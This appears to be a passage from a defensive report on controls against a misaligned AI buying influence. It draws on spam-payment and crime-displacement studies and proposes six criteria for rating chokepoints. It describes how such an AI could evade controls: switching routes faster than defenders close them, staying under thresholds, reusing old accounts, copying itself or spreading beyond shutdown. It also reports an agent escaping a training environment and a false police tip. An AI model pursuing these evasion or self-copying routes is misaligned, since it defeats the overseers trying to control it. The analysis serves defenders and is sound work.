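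Levchenko and colleagues had predicted that cutting off payments would work, but hadn't tested it. Soon afterwards, brand owners began sending complaints to the card networks, which could fine a bank for serving sellers of counterfeit goods. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes for two years through 429 orders. Each programme supplied online shops and paid spammers a commission. When a merchant account that a programme used to accept cards went out of use, the researchers recorded what happened to their next purchase.

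| Next purchase | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Overall, complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks and barely changed the share who could no longer take payments, but the effect differed greatly between products. Among software sellers, purchases stopped succeeding after 38% of the accounts with complaints, compared with 18% of the others. Among pharmacies, the figures were 13% and 18%. These percentages are rough because only 16 software accounts had complaints, but they are consistent with a report by Savage (2013), who co-wrote both studies, that 90% of the counterfeit-software programmes had folded, while the pharmacies suffered a smaller but still significant effect.

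McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. A large software company complained about every programme and pursued each new account as it appeared, so banks had no reason to accept such a customer. The complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies were richer and better organised. The software company was also lucky, because one of the four banks used by the sellers it was targeting was caught up in an unrelated banking crisis at about the same time.

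The surviving sellers adapted. Two programmes that sold software kept their banks by dropping the products of the company that was complaining. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents to block investigators' test purchases, but this also drove away real customers. One spammer said that only about 10% of his orders still went through. According to McCoy (2016), the companies that processed these payments were by then sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

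### Spammers collect money, but campaigns only spend it

Levchenko and colleagues found that the bottleneck for spammers was the supply of banks willing to accept payments for dubious sellers. Spammers need these banks because they have to collect money from thousands of strangers, most of whom will pay only by card. An AI buying ads would need only one working card, and it would be paying a respectable platform. The spam results therefore don't show that banks could stop an AI from paying for influence.

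They apply much better to the businesses an AI might buy from. Sellers of fake accounts or phone verifications have to collect money from many customers, as the spammers did. In *Undermining Cybercrime* (2017), Pandey, Brunt and McCoy studied the leaked records of a service that attacked websites for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, the service turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to follow.

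An AI customer might follow a seller that switches to cryptocurrency, because it can set up a wallet in moments. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency*, argue that this access could give agents new ways to do harm. But a seller that loses most of its human customers may close, leaving the AI with nobody to buy from. A control that only works on people could still limit an AI, because the AI would depend on markets that people keep in business.

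Spammers also give up when they stop making a profit. An AI would have to give up for that reason only if it had to earn its own money, and controls on receiving payments would then affect it directly.

### How often do adversaries switch?

Hijackers are a closer match in motive, since most weren't seeking profit. In the early 1970s, US airports installed metal detectors and began screening passengers. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to what works against crime, summarises a review of five studies of airport security. The review found that screening prevented about six hijackings per unit of time, while other attacks rose by about seven. The combined effect was not statistically significant.

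These figures count a hijacking and a kidnapping equally, so they don't show whether total harm fell. Enders and Sandler also found that some kinds of attack rise and fall together. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and also incidents involving diplomats, so a control can reduce activities it wasn't aimed at.

Ordinary criminals switch less often. *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bower, 2017) reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects and found displacement in 26% of the cases it checked. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, crime also fell in places or categories that the project hadn't targeted about as often as it was displaced. In Sweden, new identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud, with no sign that the fraudsters had moved to other crimes. Some displacement may have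 gone unseen, because offenders can move to crimes that victims rarely report.

The center attributes this to people knowing only a few ways to commit crimes, having limited time and avoiding unfamiliar places. These limits are much weaker for an AI. A language model has read about ad platforms, survey panels and freelance sites, and may learn to use another one in minutes. An AI doesn't always switch, though. In one simulated run, Mythos 5 gave up after finding email blocked and a captcha in its way. Still, the 26% is probably too optimistic for an AI, and it would be safer to plan for one that switches whenever another route is worth using.

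### Criteria for comparing controls

Levchenko and colleagues judged a control by what it costs to operate and how much it harms the spammer, counting both the cost of replacing whatever the control removed and the sales lost in the meantime. For an influence campaign, which has no sales, the equivalent loss could be time before a vote. Adapting their approach to an AI that can switch routes gives six criteria.

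| Criterion | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Coverage | What share of the useful routes pass through this step? |
| Substitution | How many alternatives are there, and what do they cost? |
| Burden | How many honest people would the control delay, charge or exclude? |
| Enforcement | Who would have to act, and what would they lose by acting? |
| Speed | Can defenders close a route faster than an AI can replace it? |
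| Basis | Does the control rely on a test that AI can pass, or on something scarce? |

Controls that cover more routes also tend to burden legitimate users more. The control that doubled every price in the example would also halve what a charity or a small shop could buy. A defender can reduce this burden by applying the control only above a certain amount or only to new customers, but an AI might then stay below that amount or use an old account.

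Speed matters because closing a route once is rarely enough. If defenders take d days to find and close a route, and the AI takes r days to replace it, the route is open for this share of the time:

d / (d + r).

If an account takes ten days to replace and defenders need 30 days to close each one, the route is open 75% of the time. If defenders need only five days, it is open 33% of the time. But if the AI can replace the account in ten minutes, the route is open more than 99% of the time even when defenders close each account in five days. This is why losing a bank, which took longer to replace, disrupted spammers more than losing a web address.

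Enforcement depends on someone having both the power and a reason to act. The software company was losing sales, and the card networks could threaten banks with fines. A lawful ad against a bill harms no company in that way, so there may be no complaint. The business best placed to act may also lose paying customers by acting, as Meta would if it verified every advertiser.

A chokepoint can also be harder to use when it is in another country. Levchenko and colleagues doubted that foreign banks would respond quickly to pressure, partly because the sales might be legal where those banks were based. They suggested asking American card issuers to refuse payments to the banks involved. Issuers could update a list of those banks faster than a spammer could find a new bank.

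A control that relies on a test gets weaker as models improve. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes simplified versions of the tasks an AI would need to complete to copy itself across the internet, including passing know-your-customer checks and buying computing power. Across 11 of these evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI cautions that the real tasks are harder. But newer models have since appeared, so any rating of such a control needs a date and a plan for repeating the rating.

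A control that relies on something scarce, such as a working SIM card, avoids this problem. But the scarce thing can become cheaper if more people start selling it, so a defender should watch its price.

### What changes when the adversary is an AI

An AI can run many copies of itself, and the copies can try several routes at once. A human group has to divide its staff between routes or try them one after another. But the copies share weaknesses. A habit that gives one copy away may also expose the rest, and a developer that finds one copy misbehaving can stop every copy it hosts.

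Delays are less useful as a defence against a patient AI. Making a new account wait a month before it can buy ads would hinder a scammer more than an AI with no deadline. But waiting is risky for the AI, because its developer might detect or replace it. If the chance of one or the other happening were 5% a month, a figure invented for illustration, the chance within a year would be 46%.

Penalties may work better when they fall on account sellers, payment companies and businesses that leave their AI agents unsupervised, because the threat of prison deters people who might help an AI but not the AI itself.

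An AI acting alone has no legal identity, while an agent with a delegated account can rely on the account owner's. A defender should therefore score each control twice, once for each kind of AI.

Unlike a human group, an AI can be switched off by its developer. This closes every route at once, including all three in the example, because a model that isn't running can't buy ads or write emails.

Stopping an agent can take hours in practice. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an agent reached the internet from a training environment. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got through to an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and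 a half hours after the alert. An agent sending one email a second could send 9,000 in that time. Anthropic took two months to notice a false tip to the police, so noticing a problem may take much longer than acting on it.

Developers can't cut off access to models they have openly released. AISI points out that people can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals, and that the developer can't repair weaknesses in copies it no longer hosts. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open models about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A safeguard that works only on closed models therefore gives defenders some time, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", before open models reach similar abilities.

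A misaligned AI on a developer's servers couldn't switch to an open model as easily as a human propagandist could, because the open model would be a different system and might not share the AI's goal. The AI would have to steal a copy of itself or persuade the other model to adopt its goal, and both are harder than opening another ad account.

An open model still needs a computer to run on, so a hosting company or the machine's owner may be able to stop it. That becomes harder if the AI can spread. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that if agents learned to copy themselves and obtain computing power, no single party could shut them all down. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) covers a paper that rates agents that never stop as a bigger risk than agents that go rogue during a task. In AISI's tests up to 2025, models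 were much better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto a new machine and staying there. While that remains true, cutting off a machine is likely to stop the agent running on it.
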